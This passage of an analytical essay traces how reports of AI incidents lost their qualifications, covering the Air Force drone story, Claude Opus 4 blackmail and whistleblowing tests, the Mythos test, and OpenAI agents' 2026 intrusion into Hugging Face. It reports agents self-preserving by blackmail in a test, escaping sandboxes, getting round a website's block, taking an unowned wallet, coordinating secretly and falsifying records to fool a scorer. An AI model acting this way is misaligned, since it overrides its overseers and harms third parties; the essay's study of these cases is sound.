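The directors had prepared little beyond the vote itself. WilmerHale found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever had assumed that employees would not feel strongly either way, and he avoided the internet for most of the weekend. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Publishing the memo would also have revealed that much of it came from Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge. That may help explain their silence, but they could still have described one or two incidents in general terms.

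Others were talking in the meantime. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees, "There's been an evil coup." This is second-hand, and the directors were hardly neutral. If the reports were accurate, though, employees were hearing from people they knew and admired that they had been robbed, while the board offered them an abstract phrase about candour. The word "coup" also settled who was to blame before anyone had discussed what Altman had done. (It later changed sides. Musk's lawsuit used it for Microsoft's alleged part in taking control of the board.)

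The statements that came out were poorly suited to stopping rumors. Lightcap's memo and Shear's post were mostly denials, and a denial that leaves the event unexplained is the kind of correction that least reduces the continued influence effect. The board's second statement was a little fuller than the first but still gave no example. Only the rumors offered a detailed explanation of why four people would suddenly fire the most famous executive in the industry.

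Mowshowitz believes that the firing would have succeeded if the board had been open about its reasons from the start. He may be right, but employees had other reasons to want Altman back. Microsoft had offered them jobs, much of their wealth depended on OpenAI's value, and many feared that the company would collapse. Murati was afraid of it "completely blowing up". Sutskever had written down most of the case against Altman, but he still signed the letter for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. Hearing the board's reasons might not have changed other employees' minds either.

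A public example, such as the disputed safety review, would probably have changed what outsiders argued about, because they could have checked it with OpenAI's lawyers and with Murati. People would still have talked about effective altruism, but they would have had to explain why directors with no connection to the movement were making the same complaint.

### How far one case goes

The dull phrase in the board's announcement described its reasons better than any of the popular theories did, so an official explanation is not always a cover for the real one. The case also shows that a rumor can be right about the topic of a dispute but wrong about its cause, and calling such a rumor simply true or false would miss that difference.

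This single case is very weak evidence of how often first official explanations hold up. Suppose someone starts by considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After one case in which the explanation held up, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of two-thirds, but the rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Researchers would need several more cases to narrow that range much, and they would have to choose them without knowing how they turned out.

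Altman's firing is unusually well documented because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found. The main question was also what four directors believed, and witnesses can testify about that. When a model does something strange, investigators can't usefully question it under oath, and the best evidence is usually a log that belongs to the company.

The testimony also came slowly. Toner's examples appeared six months after the firing, Sutskever's memo after two years and Murati's account after two and a half. By then "effective altruist" had become an insult in fights over AI policy. No one has measured how many of the people who learned the term from the firing later heard the testimony.

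## Model incidents in which a qualified claim became a simpler story

When a model does something alarming, the first description usually comes from someone with access the public lacks, such as a military officer, an AI company or a senator after a private briefing. The claim often needs a qualification, for example that the event happened in a test. Several of the best-known stories about AI models since 2023 lost such a qualification in retelling or never had it.

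### The Air Force drone, 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a two-day conference on the future of air combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and the programmer Simon Willison copied the key passage to his blog on 1 June. In Willison's (2023) copy, Hamilton describes "one simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy missile sites but needed a human's permission for each strike. By his account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator "in the simulation".

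Even on this account, nobody died. But readers retold it as a story about a drone killing its operator, and the defence press made it more dramatic, as in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, checked an Instagram video posted on 2 June about a drone that "had a mind of its own".

By then the correction was already out, or nearly out. On the evening of Thursday, 1 June, the Air Force denied running any such test, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice the society added to its website on Friday, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a thought experiment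 from outside the military.

The story therefore contained two errors. Hamilton mistakenly described a simulation that had never taken place, and people who retold the story dropped the word "simulated". Even a careful reader who traced the story back to the society's own report on the morning of 1 June would have read that there had been a simulated test.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a long document about how the model had behaved in tests. In one test, the model worked for a fictional company and learned that the company planned to replace it. It also came across damaging information about the engineer responsible for the replacement. The model often threatened to reveal this information, and it made the threat in 84% of runs even when the replacement was a more capable model with the same values.

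The system card explained that the testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as appealing to the people in charge. News headlines that day still described a model that turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. This made a choice between two options in a fictional office sound like the model's regular behavior toward Anthropic's staff.

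The story soon reached Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which Representative Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail test. Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Clark's answer was reasonable, since safety tests are meant to find bad behaviour before customers do, but in giving it he also conceded that the behaviour was real.

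According to the system card for the same release, the model would also sometimes lock users out of systems or email the press and law enforcement. This happened in test scenarios where users were committing serious wrongdoing and the model had command-line access and instructions to take initiative. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left out the instructions when he summarised this on X, and some people there concluded that Anthropic had built its product to report users. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour was not a new feature, was impossible in normal use, and appeared only when testers gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

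Bowman's explanation was accurate about how most people used Claude in May 2025. It is less accurate now, because companies routinely give models command-line access and tell them to work without supervision. The system card was more careful, advising users against instructions that invite bold action in ethically doubtful settings.

### The espionage report, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Three qualifications were in the report itself:

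- Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.
- Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.
- Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results.

Senator Chris Murphy responded on X that AI would destroy us sooner than people thought unless regulating it immediately became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted to scare the public into regulating open-source models out of existence. Neither said much about whether Anthropic's report was right. Security researchers raised a better objection, that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would let others check its claims.

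LeCun's reading has some support, because Anthropic does favour regulation. But the attackers used Claude, whose weights are not public, so the report is poorly suited to arguing against open-source models in particular.

A day later, Anthropic corrected a point that had played little part in the argument. Its announcement had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second. If "several" meant three, the original figure was several hundred times too high. The error, which was introduced by Anthropic rather than by journalists, exaggerated the AI's superhuman speed.

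### Mythos and the National Security Agency, June 2026

The story that an AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, began on 11 June 2026. At a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream" (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*), Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

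In this case the qualifications emerged after the unqualified claim. The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June. The quotation spread on social media about a week later, and Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". The NSA was the source of Warner's information but had confirmed nothing. Other posts then described the agency as the victim.

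Some news sites also partly simplified the claim. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* has a subheading in which the NSA "warns" of the breach, but the article notes that no government agency had confirmed it.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, posted a correction on 21 June. He warned against reading the quotation literally and admitted that "it was a mistake not to have added caveats". Two days later an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities during a joint test with US intelligence agencies. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official added that finding flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to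 comment.

The test was therefore red-teaming, an exercise in which the government attacked its own systems to find weaknesses. It is less certain how far Mythos got. Warner said it "broke into" the systems, citing a general who had not spoken publicly about it. The official, who spoke anonymously, said it "identified" weaknesses. They could both be right if the model found some flaws within hours and used them later, or if Warner was speaking loosely.

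People who debunked the rumor did not always respect this uncertainty. Joshi sensibly guessed that the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* restated this guess as fact, saying that testers had paired Mythos with other tools under simulated conditions. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* supposes, without a source, that the agency used replicas of its networks. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says the agencies ran the model against their own classified environments. A reader who went from the rumor to the corrections could easily have come away with a new unsupported belief, that no real system was involved.

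At the hearing on 11 June, Warner described a test that had already happened. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Tom's Hardware caused further confusion by misdating the test to 11 June, and presented it as the missing explanation for the ban. The Next Web links the ban to a separate dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The test may still have influenced the ban, but the apparent one-day gap between them comes from the wrong date.

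Warner's own argument hardly featured in any of this. In Virtual Uncle's longer version of the remarks, Warner said "thank God it was Anthropic" and then argued that the country could not rely on voluntary testing because a less ethical company might build the next such model.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents, September 2026

On 26 September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources were unnamed. The article included several conditions:

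- Some incidents came from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- The count included failed attempts to get round safeguards as well as successful ones.
- Most incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the tests.

Less than 90 minutes later, Gary Marcus published *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026). He reproduced part of the article and responded to the point about harm by asking about the remaining incidents, a fair question. But "toll" is a word for casualties, and "risen" implied that the number had grown from the "dozens" OpenAI had mentioned days before, when the two figures were counts of different things. He also called for a temporary recall of general-purpose AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

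The companies and agencies had confirmed much less at that point. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was reviewing several cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Department of Education found no impact on its website or databases. The evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The agencies' statements don't rule out a very large number of incidents, because a failed break-in counts as an incident under Axios's description even though it does no damage.

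Three different numbers were in circulation within a month:

- "Tens of thousands" covered problematic steps by models at more than one company, in tests and outside them.
- "Dozens" was the number of further cases OpenAI had acknowledged since the Hugging Face intrusion in which its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.
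- Nineteen was the number of incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted them.

The number of incidents depends on what is counted. OpenAI's page lists the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident, but hundreds of agents took part in it, so counting by agent would produce a count in the hundreds.

The amount of testing matters too. Mills reported that Anthropic's newest model tried to escape its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial experiment, in which the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs:

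10,000 / 0.015 ≈ 670,000

The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour should produce a count roughly in the tens of thousands. Ordinary tests should produce a lower rate than adversarial ones, but there are many other kinds of misbehaviour to add. A company that doubled its testing would double its count without its models getting any worse. Mills treats the size of the count as a sign that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew, but the count can't support that claim without a rate.

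The confirmed figures, by contrast, were too low in September. The four incidents OpenAI published in mid-October had all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. The October list may also be incomplete.

### Where the conditions went

| Case | First public source | Condition lost or missing | Who spread each version | Correction or later account | Short version |
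|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone, 2023 | A conference report of Hamilton's talk | Simulated, and in fact only imagined | Alarming: defence press and social media. Qualified: the Air Force, the society and fact-checkers | 1–2 June 2023, by the Air Force and Hamilton | An AI drone killed its operator |
| Opus 4 and blackmail, 2025 | Anthropic's system card | A fictional company and only two options | Alarming: headlines. Qualified: the system card | None needed, since the source gave the conditions | Claude blackmailed an engineer |
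| Opus 4 and reporting, 2025 | Anthropic's system card and Bowman's post | Unusual tools and instructions | Alarming: users of X. Qualified: Bowman | Bowman deleted and explained his post | Claude will report you |
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's report | Human direction, few successes and invented results | Warning: Murphy. Bid for regulation: LeCun | 14 November 2025, by Anthropic, on speed only | An AI ran a spying campaign, or Anthropic wants regulation |
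| Mythos, 2026 | Warner's remark at a hearing | An authorised test, with an uncertain outcome | Alarming: social media and some news sites. Qualified: Joshi and an unnamed official | 21 and 23 June 2026 | An AI hacked the NSA |
| Incident counts, 2026 | Axios, from unnamed sources | Tests, failures and mostly no known harm | Alarming: Marcus. Qualified: Axios | Later disclosures, which counted something else | Tens of thousands of AI incidents |

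The last column gives the form in which people most easily pass each story on. Nobody has measured how many still believe it.

In most of these cases, people kept the verb ("killed", "blackmailed", "broke into") and dropped the setting ("in a simulation", "in an invented company", "with permission"). Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow that definite and dramatic wording provokes emotion, which helps a claim spread. That is probably part of the reason, but the setting also takes longer to explain, and a reader who has never heard of red-teaming may not see why it matters.

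The people closest to the evidence made many of these mistakes, so social media can't be blamed for all of them. Hamilton described a test that never happened. Bowman left out the instructions, Anthropic got the speed wrong, and Warner did not say that the break-in was authorised. Joshi, a professional journalist, quoted accurately but blamed himself for the missing caveats. Mills's article included the conditions, but its headline did not.

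The corrections came fairly quickly once a story had become popular, within about two days for the drone and over the same weekend for the NSA rumor. Several also had features that made corrections more effective in experiments. Hamilton, Bowman and Joshi each corrected his own words and gave an explanation to replace the one he withdrew. Rubinson praised Joshi but doubted that such corrections reach the people who believed the original. She gave no figures for these cases, though the election studies found something similar.

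Some of the alarming versions came from outside the safety camp. Marcus is sceptical of the technology, but a story about insecure agents fitted what he had been saying for more than a year. Tom's Hardware sorted reactions to the Mythos story on a Reddit forum for Claude users into three groups. Most commenters took it as evidence of poor government security. Another large group suspected exaggeration or an Anthropic marketing stunt, and a minority thought the others were underestimating how fast AI was improving. The marketing explanation was weak because the claim had come from a senator quoting a general, and Anthropic had refused to discuss it.

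### Undue dismissal

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the cyber analyst Shoshanna Cox joking about the NSA rumor. Classified systems are "airgapped", or physically cut off from the internet, so Mythos would first have had to drive to the NSA's headquarters and find parking. Her reply is right about the claim that an AI had broken in from outside, but it has no bearing on the test, because the people running the test already worked with those systems.

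The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web. But in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, more than 100 security experts and executives argued against restricting Mythos, calling it "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their argument is hardly reassuring about AI in general, since it means that other models can do much the same.

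The sceptical reading of the Opus 4 results became harder to defend after the real intrusions of 2026. In 2025 a sceptic could reasonably say that the blackmail test showed only what a model does when its testers remove every other option. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a real attack in which the intruder stole data over several days. In one of the June incidents that Forlini describes, a government website blocked an OpenAI agent that was looking for data. The agent got round the controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent in a test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it for a payment, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

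In these incidents, as in the 2025 test, an agent has a task, finds the permitted route closed, and takes a forbidden one. They support the general warning that models will sometimes do this, including on systems that belong to other people. They don't show that models blackmail anyone outside tests. They also don't show that models act to preserve themselves, because these agents were trying to finish tasks that people had set. The 84% figure is still not a forecast, because it comes from one scenario and could change a great deal if that scenario changed slightly.

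Hamilton's thought experiment also looks more plausible than it did. His imaginary drone attacked its operator because its training rewarded hits, whatever the operator wanted. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gives a similar explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. When an automated grader fails to notice cheating, it rewards the cheating, which makes it more likely next time. Hamilton was right about the mechanism, but the attack he described never happened, and people who repeat it as fact are still mistaken.

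Since the Hugging Face intrusion, it is no longer reasonable to doubt the espionage report on the grounds that a model couldn't do most of the work of a break-in. But the later intrusions can't show who was behind the 2025 campaign, or that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Both claims still depend on Anthropic's records.

Companies can be too dismissive as well. Mills reported that some people at OpenAI considered the Hugging Face intrusion a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe. They may be right about severity, and Sam Altman said that week that the intrusion was still the worst event the company had seen. But Kahn describes an agent escaping its test environment again on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced new safeguards. The agent used the system that looks up website addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. That is far less serious than breaking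 into a company, but it shows that the earlier repairs were incomplete.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

These cases can't show that first reports about AI models are usually wrong, because each is well known partly for having been misreported. When a company publishes a test result and everyone repeats it correctly, fact-checkers have little reason to write about it.

The effect of this selection can be large. Suppose people distort a share p of all reports about model behaviour, and a distorted report is k times as likely as an accurate one to become a famous case. Then the share of famous cases that involve distortion is

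kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If people distort only 5% of reports and k is 50, about 72% of the famous cases will involve distortion. If they distort half of all reports, the share rises to 98%. Readers can't distinguish between these two rates from a handful of famous cases, although they could trust nearly every report at the lower rate and only half at the higher one. Choosing cases because a condition was dropped is worse, since the share will then be 100% regardless of how often people distort reports.

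There is also no agreed way to score the cases. The Mythos story is false if it means that an outsider hacked the NSA, but possibly true if it means that an AI broke into classified systems during a test. A scorer could mark it wrong or nearly right, depending on the error rate they wanted.

To estimate how often reports are distorted, researchers would have to take every report about a model's behaviour from a fixed period, decide in advance what counts as distortion, and follow each report long enough to learn what happened. They would also need to account for differences in what companies publish. Anthropic appears in four of the five episodes, which may reflect how much it discloses more than how its models behave, since people have much less to distort when a company keeps its test results private.

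## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, from first report to investigation

Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, the two companies and a small team of outside researchers gave five increasingly detailed accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. The last drew on text the attacking agents wrote while reasoning through their tasks. Most of the rival explanations appeared within about a week of OpenAI's admission, when the public had seen none of that text, so the August findings are a reasonable test of them.

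### Five accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face went first, on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had touched customers' data. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and named two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken, or a freely downloadable model without any. Neither was right. (Klonick writes that the company suspected a leading laboratory, but its post does not mention this.)

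On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI blamed "a combination" of models, including its newest public model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and an "even more capable pre-release model", and said they had been trying to get the test's solutions. It did not say when the attack took place, how the models had worked together or why its own controls had failed.

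These questions were still open three days later, Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, asked for far more information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked whether a top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

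The third account came in two parts. On 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline that dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The next day OpenAI added that the stronger model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Forlini pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew exactly when the company had realised its models were responsible.

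On 5 August, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI gave a partial account at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, tracing the activity back to May. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another notes on an improvised message board, and had broken into OpenAI's own systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI cleared the board in early July, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed testing, but two days later the agents had a new board. Simon Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), was that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

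The talk also helped explain the escape notes that Reuters' unnamed sources had described in July. Those notes were apparently meant for future versions of the agent that wrote them. But Forlini reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that Wallace and Dalton described similar notes that agents had left for one another. The speakers did not say how many agents had joined the attack or who at OpenAI had noticed the earlier activity.

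The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and three outside researchers published a 91-page investigation of the agents' behaviour. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI still had not released the exact prompt it had given the agents.

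### The readings that formed first

By 29 July Klonick had sorted the reaction into three narratives: awe at the models, fear of them, and criticism of the people running them. She wanted legislators, some of whom had introduced a bill within days of OpenAI's admission, to act on the criticism.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was her example of the first. He found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate their ability, although his company hosts open models and he used the incident to argue for wider access to AI. The best argument for this reading is that the agents succeeded against a real company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also treated the attack as evidence of growing ability, particularly in models with their safeguards removed.

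The safety camp saw the attack as vindication. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI thought it demonstrated the threat from superintelligent AI. AI safety experts cited in Casey Newton's Platformer column made a more specific argument. Before the attack, OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of hacking ability in a written policy and promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until adequate safeguards existed. The definition includes finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploiting them without human help, which the models seemed to have done. This argument is stronger than a general claim of vindication because OpenAI had set the threshold itself. Klonick also places Sean Cassidy, the head of security at the financial technology company Plaid, in this group because he called it the most important day in information security, though anyone who took the attack seriously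 could have said the same.

Security professionals such as Dan Guido and Jake Williams favoured the control-failure reading. Williams said that what one person calls a model escaping its sandbox (its closed test environment), another would call an admission of having built the sandbox wrong. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stressed that OpenAI had turned the guardrails off on purpose, so the test measured the most the models could do, not how they behave with customers. After Hugging Face's timeline came out, The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* repeated TechCrunch's comparison of the agent to a bear trying every cooler in a campsite until one opened. The control-failure reading required no guesses about the models' inner workings, since OpenAI had already admitted reducing the safeguards.

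Around 23 July, Alderson wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent* that most commentators seemed to think the incident was a publicity stunt. A Bluesky user told Newton that the story was "basically a marketing pitch" from a company that depends on investment, with unnamed insiders to confirm how powerful its product was. That motive is reasonable to suspect, but Alderson's main objection to the publicity-stunt theory was that Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI said anything.

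Newton also received two dismissals on Bluesky that did not accuse anyone of lying. One user argued that a model has no intentions, so the only intent came from the prompt. Another said the model was merely acting out the hacker stories and science fiction in its training data. Newton replied that a company can be responsible for a model it does not fully control, and that if science fiction does teach models to break into companies, people should worry more.

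The security expert Marcus Hutchins was more careful than proponents of the stunt theory. He accepted that the intrusion had happened, but told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI's post gives that description some support, since it includes a chart of how well recent models perform in hacking tests and invites security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Hutchins thought the main problem was recklessness, with weak guardrails, a badly isolated test and too little monitoring for anyone to stop the intrusion in time.

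Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected in the same article to the companies' story of an AI "going rogue", which he thought shifted blame to the model. OpenAI's post does not contain the word "rogue", which journalists introduced in articles such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Klingebiel's complaint still has some merit, because the post describes most of the actions as the models' own, but he blamed the companies for a phrase that came partly from the press.

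The last reading focused on defenders' access to models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Willison (2026) thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, set up an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools and led a coalition that published a letter defending open models.

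This complaint lost some of its qualifications as it spread. Straight Arrow reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself, but Hugging Face had described using the model, GLM-5.2, to analyse its logs after its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Straight Arrow and Platformer reported that OpenAI's models were unusable, as well as Anthropic's, but according to Forlini, Hugging Face's later timeline identified the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had also said from the start that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

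### What the agents did and why

The August reports attribute most of the attack to the unreleased prototype. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate that it accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. On 28 July, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had said that Sam Altman was in Washington to push for the rollout of OpenAI's latest model, "which just hacked into Hugging Face". Axios may have meant GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only a small part of the attack, or an upcoming model, in which case OpenAI contradicted the claim the same day.

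OpenAI's technical report also discloses an incident involving a different internal model, from the same family as the company's forthcoming Astra. On 19 July, agents running this model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of one of OpenAI's own systems. Like the earlier prototype, the model was not meant for release, but it was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

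Early reports often described a single attacker. Axios blamed "one of [OpenAI's] models" in its headline, and Schulman assumed in a question that one agent was in charge of others. Investigators found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, but a few began assigning work to the rest.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But among the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. Most agents may have stayed out only because they never found the board.

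The early claim that held up worst was about whether the agents knew they were crossing a limit. A heading in Forlini's 29 July article said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". She based this partly on a remark by Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had noticed that the agent ran its destructive cloud commands only in a mode that simulates them. That was evidence of caution about doing damage, but it could not show what the agents understood, because Hugging Face had a record of their actions but not of their reasoning.

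In their reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One noted that it was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was part of the test, and found none. If those transcripts were a random sample of 30, as many as 10% of all the agents could still have thought so, or about 26% if the sample was 10.

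A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. No agent tried to alert a human, though a search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found between three and six agents that had considered it.

OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were after the test's solutions turned out to be incomplete. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

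The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, so "They were stealing the answers" is a poor summary but not entirely false.

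Commentators soon exaggerated the corrected story too. Forlini and Kahn (2026), the latter in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, both called the attack "an elaborate cover up". The agents did try hard to falsify records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. But wherever the investigators saw agents reasoning about falsifying transcripts, the target was the automated scorer. Agents also dodged automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. "Cover-up" suggests an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff, for which the evidence is much weaker.

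The August evidence also bears on the two dismissals Newton heard on Bluesky. The prompt did ask for hacking, but it told each agent to exploit one particular flaw in one program and warned that other methods would fail. The attack on Hugging Face went against those instructions, so its aim did not come from the prompt alone. OpenAI puts more weight on training rewards than on science fiction. It found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training then reinforced it.

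### What OpenAI had noticed

In its July admission OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily have taken this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. The technical report gives a less flattering sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
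- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.
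- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's models to the attack a day later.

Agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first of these signs and two weeks after the second. The security team discovered unusual activity on 19 July, as OpenAI said, but the attack had ended six days earlier.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff had identified the board on 27 June, so the information apparently did not reach those leaders. OpenAI's blog post summarising its findings mentions the sighting in May but not the June alert or the advice to let the run continue. Anyone who read only the summary would miss the clearest example of a warning that staff partly understood but did not act on.

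OpenAI had a system that reads models' reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be right, but OpenAI has also used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring, so success on this case is weak evidence of how well the system would have worked in July. Greenblatt, who had used AI to analyse the agents' logs, said the results were often wrong or missed important details, which Kahn takes as a reason to doubt this defence. Delangue thought the omission was basic. In contrast to his first reaction, he told Forlini that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

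### The limits on the outside investigators

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked under conditions that OpenAI set. They list these in their report:

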